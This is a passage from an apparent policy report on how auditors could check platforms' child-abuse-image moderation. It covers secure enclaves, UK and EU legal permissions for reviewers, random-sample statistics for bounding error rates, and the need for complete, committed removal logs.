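Enclaves also have flaws, and researchers have found several that let someone who controls the machine learn an enclave's secrets or interfere with its work. This is a serious problem for an audit, because the company under audit may well control the machine. Attestations identify the firmware and software that the enclave used, so an auditor can reject versions with known flaws. But a flaw discovered after the audit could cast doubt on its results.

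Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. If an attacker has an independent 2% chance of breaking each of three enclaves, the chance of breaking all three, and so being able to fake every attestation, is 0.02³, or 0.0008%. The chance of breaking at least one, which is enough to leak the images, is 1 − 0.98³, or nearly 6%.

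Ansari lists subverted attestation among the risks from companies that run AI models. Commercial technology exists for 15 of the 20 governance methods in the review, but Ansari considers none of them adequate against an operator with a state's resources. An ordinary company has fewer resources, so enclaves may be good enough for many moderation audits.

### People who may lawfully look

Hotline analysts judge abuse images every day, and the Canadian Centre's analysts did so for the audit of LAION-5B. The Internet Watch Foundation confirmed 311,610 reports in 2025 as showing or linking to abuse material, according to the British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. That is about 850 reports a day, and a single report may cover many images. Reviewing a few hundred sampled files would therefore be a small job for such an organisation, but the organisation would need legal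 permission to do it for an audit.

The UK has begun to introduce this kind of permission for testing AI models. In November 2025 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations risked prosecution if a test produced illegal images, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Section 111 of the resulting law, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, came into force on 29 June 2026. It lets the Secretary of State create a defence for authorised people who test whether a technology can make prohibited material. The defence can cover offences involving indecent images of children, extreme pornography and intimate images.

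But section 111 doesn't authorise any testers by itself. The government first has to make regulations and get Parliament to approve them, and it does not appear to have made any yet. The regulations can set conditions for testers and fines for breaches. In a press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the government promised a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

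The section is also limited to tests of whether a technology can create prohibited material. An authorised tester could probably check whether a generator refuses new requests, and perhaps repeat old requests from a log. But the defence probably wouldn't cover reviewing photos that a matcher had removed, because that would test moderation rather than a technology's ability to make images.

The section also does not force a company to open its model to testers. In January 2026 the government was asked what effect a legal requirement to test AI models would have. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan pointed to the bill and said that "no option is off the table", but did not promise such a requirement. The government has named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. A developer's test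 of its own model may make the model safer, but it is not an independent audit.

Ofcom may be better placed than an independent auditor to audit moderation decisions. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it can audit a service or appoint an outside expert to report on one. The new law's offence of possessing an AI model made to generate abuse images has a defence for Ofcom's staff and for people who assist them in their online safety work. The offence was still not in force in late August 2026. According to the factsheet, the defence follows those in the 1978 law on indecent images of children. An outside reviewer who worked for Ofcom might therefore be able to look at images that an independent auditor could not.

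British border officers can already scan a traveller's phone in about 15 seconds for files in the Child Abuse Image Database, a police collection of known abuse images. The scan alerts the officer if it finds a match, but doesn't show the image. It can't find images that are not in the database, and the government's factsheet doesn't give the number of false alerts. An auditor could use a similar scan to look for known images that a platform had missed, but would still need someone to open the files behind a sample of the alerts.

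### Audit powers in Europe and the United States

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors much stronger rights of access. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. They must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and answer their questions. These rules apply to platforms and search engines, so a company that offers only an image generator may fall outside them.

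The company chooses its own auditor, although the Act excludes firms that have recently sold it related services. The auditor assesses whether the company met its duties under the Act, such as analysing risks and explaining its moderation decisions. The auditor doesn't have to review any particular number of removals.

The Act also lets regulators demand data to check compliance, and lets approved researchers request data to study risks to society. More detailed rules for researchers, which took effect in October 2025, allow a company to provide access inside a secure computing environment, so the researcher can analyse data without receiving a copy.

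But the Act does not exempt anyone from national laws against possessing CSAM. An auditor entitled to all relevant data may still commit a crime by opening some of it, unless the member state has made an exception.

US federal law has no equivalent of the EU's yearly audit. The Federal Trade Commission can require outside assessments when it settles a case, but the ones it required of Facebook in 2019 concerned privacy. The nearest precedent is the rule that lets defendants' lawyers inspect abuse images without receiving copies. An auditor could work the same way at a government facility, but Congress would have to change the law first.

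### What can 300 decisions show?

Trained people can't review every decision, but a random sample keeps the number of viewings low. If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* decisions contains no wrong ones is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance that 300 sampled decisions are all correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So if reviewers find no errors in 300 decisions, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when a sample of *n* decisions contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/*n* at the same confidence level. To show that fewer than one decision in 1,000 is wrong, an auditor would need a sample of about 3,000 decisions without an error.

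The sample is still useful if the auditor finds a few errors. One error in 300 decisions raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. A random sample of 300 gives almost the same limit whether the platform made 50,000 removals or 50 million.

Bad systems are even quicker to detect. Of the images Amazon reported from its training data, 99.6% were false matches, so anyone who opened ten at random would have had a 96% chance of finding only false matches.

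The calculation assumes that the reviewers are always right. If they notice only 80% of wrong removals, finding no errors in a sample of 300 puts the limit at about 1.25% instead of 1%. Reviewers may also call correct decisions wrong. If two reviewers disagreed as often as the two Dutch police experts did with votes hidden, they would differ on about 32 of the 300 files. An auditor should therefore have at least two people judge each file independently, and report both the disputed files and the clear errors.

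### Looking for missed images

Random sampling works much less well for abuse images that a platform failed to remove, because they are rare among the uploads it allowed. If one allowed upload in 100,000 is an abuse image, a random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including one. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would need to look at about 300,000 uploads, nearly all private and innocent.

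An auditor could concentrate on the uploads the platform is most likely to have wrongly allowed. Suppose a platform allowed 10 million uploads, and its classifier scored 10,000 of them just below the limit for removal. If reviewers found 30 abuse images in a random 300 of those 10,000, the platform probably missed about 1,000 in that group, with a 95% range of roughly 700 to 1,400.

The auditor would still know little about the other 9.99 million images. A sample of 300 of them with no errors would rule out an error rate above 1%, but 1% of 9.99 million is almost 100,000 images. A program in an enclave could run a different classifier on all 9.99 million and pick out the most suspicious for review. It would miss any image that both classifiers got wrong.

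### Why the sample needs a complete record

Reviewers who sample a log learn only about the removals in that log. Suppose a platform wrongly removed 5,000 photos out of 100,000 removals, and left those 5,000 out of its log. Reviewers could sample 300 of the other 95,000, find no errors, and correctly conclude that less than about 1% of the logged removals were wrong, but the error rate for all removals would be 5%. A larger sample would not help, because all 95,000 logged removals were correct.

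The auditor therefore still needs an outside count to compare with the log. The platform also has to commit to its list before the auditor samples it, for example by publishing a root hash, so that it can't alter entries once they are chosen. The auditor could then choose the entries using numbers from a public lottery, which would prevent the auditor from picking only the embarrassing ones.

The files behind the entries also have to exist. If 15 of the 300 sampled images are missing, the auditor can't replace them, because the platform may have deleted its worst mistakes. The cautious approach is to count all 15 as errors. Even if the other 285 decisions were correct, the limit on the error rate would rise from 1% to almost 8%. Platforms that delete removed images quickly would do badly under this rule, although some may have deleted them because the law required it.

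### Combining the methods

| Method | Who sees the material | Whom the auditor has to trust | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program in a secure enclave | Nobody | The chip maker, and whoever vouches for the log | That a known program got these totals from these files |
| Review by authorised people | The reviewers | The reviewers and their employer | Whether trained people agree with particular decisions |
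| Review of a random sample | The reviewers, but only a few hundred files | The reviewers, and whoever vouches that the log is complete | A limit on the error rate across all logged decisions |

An auditor could use an enclave to check all 50,000 of the platform's removals against its log, then have reviewers open a random 300. The reviewers could skip exact copies of images that three trained people had already independently judged illegal. More of the 300 would then be perceptual matches and classifier decisions, where mistakes are more likely, but the error rate would apply only to those kinds of removals.
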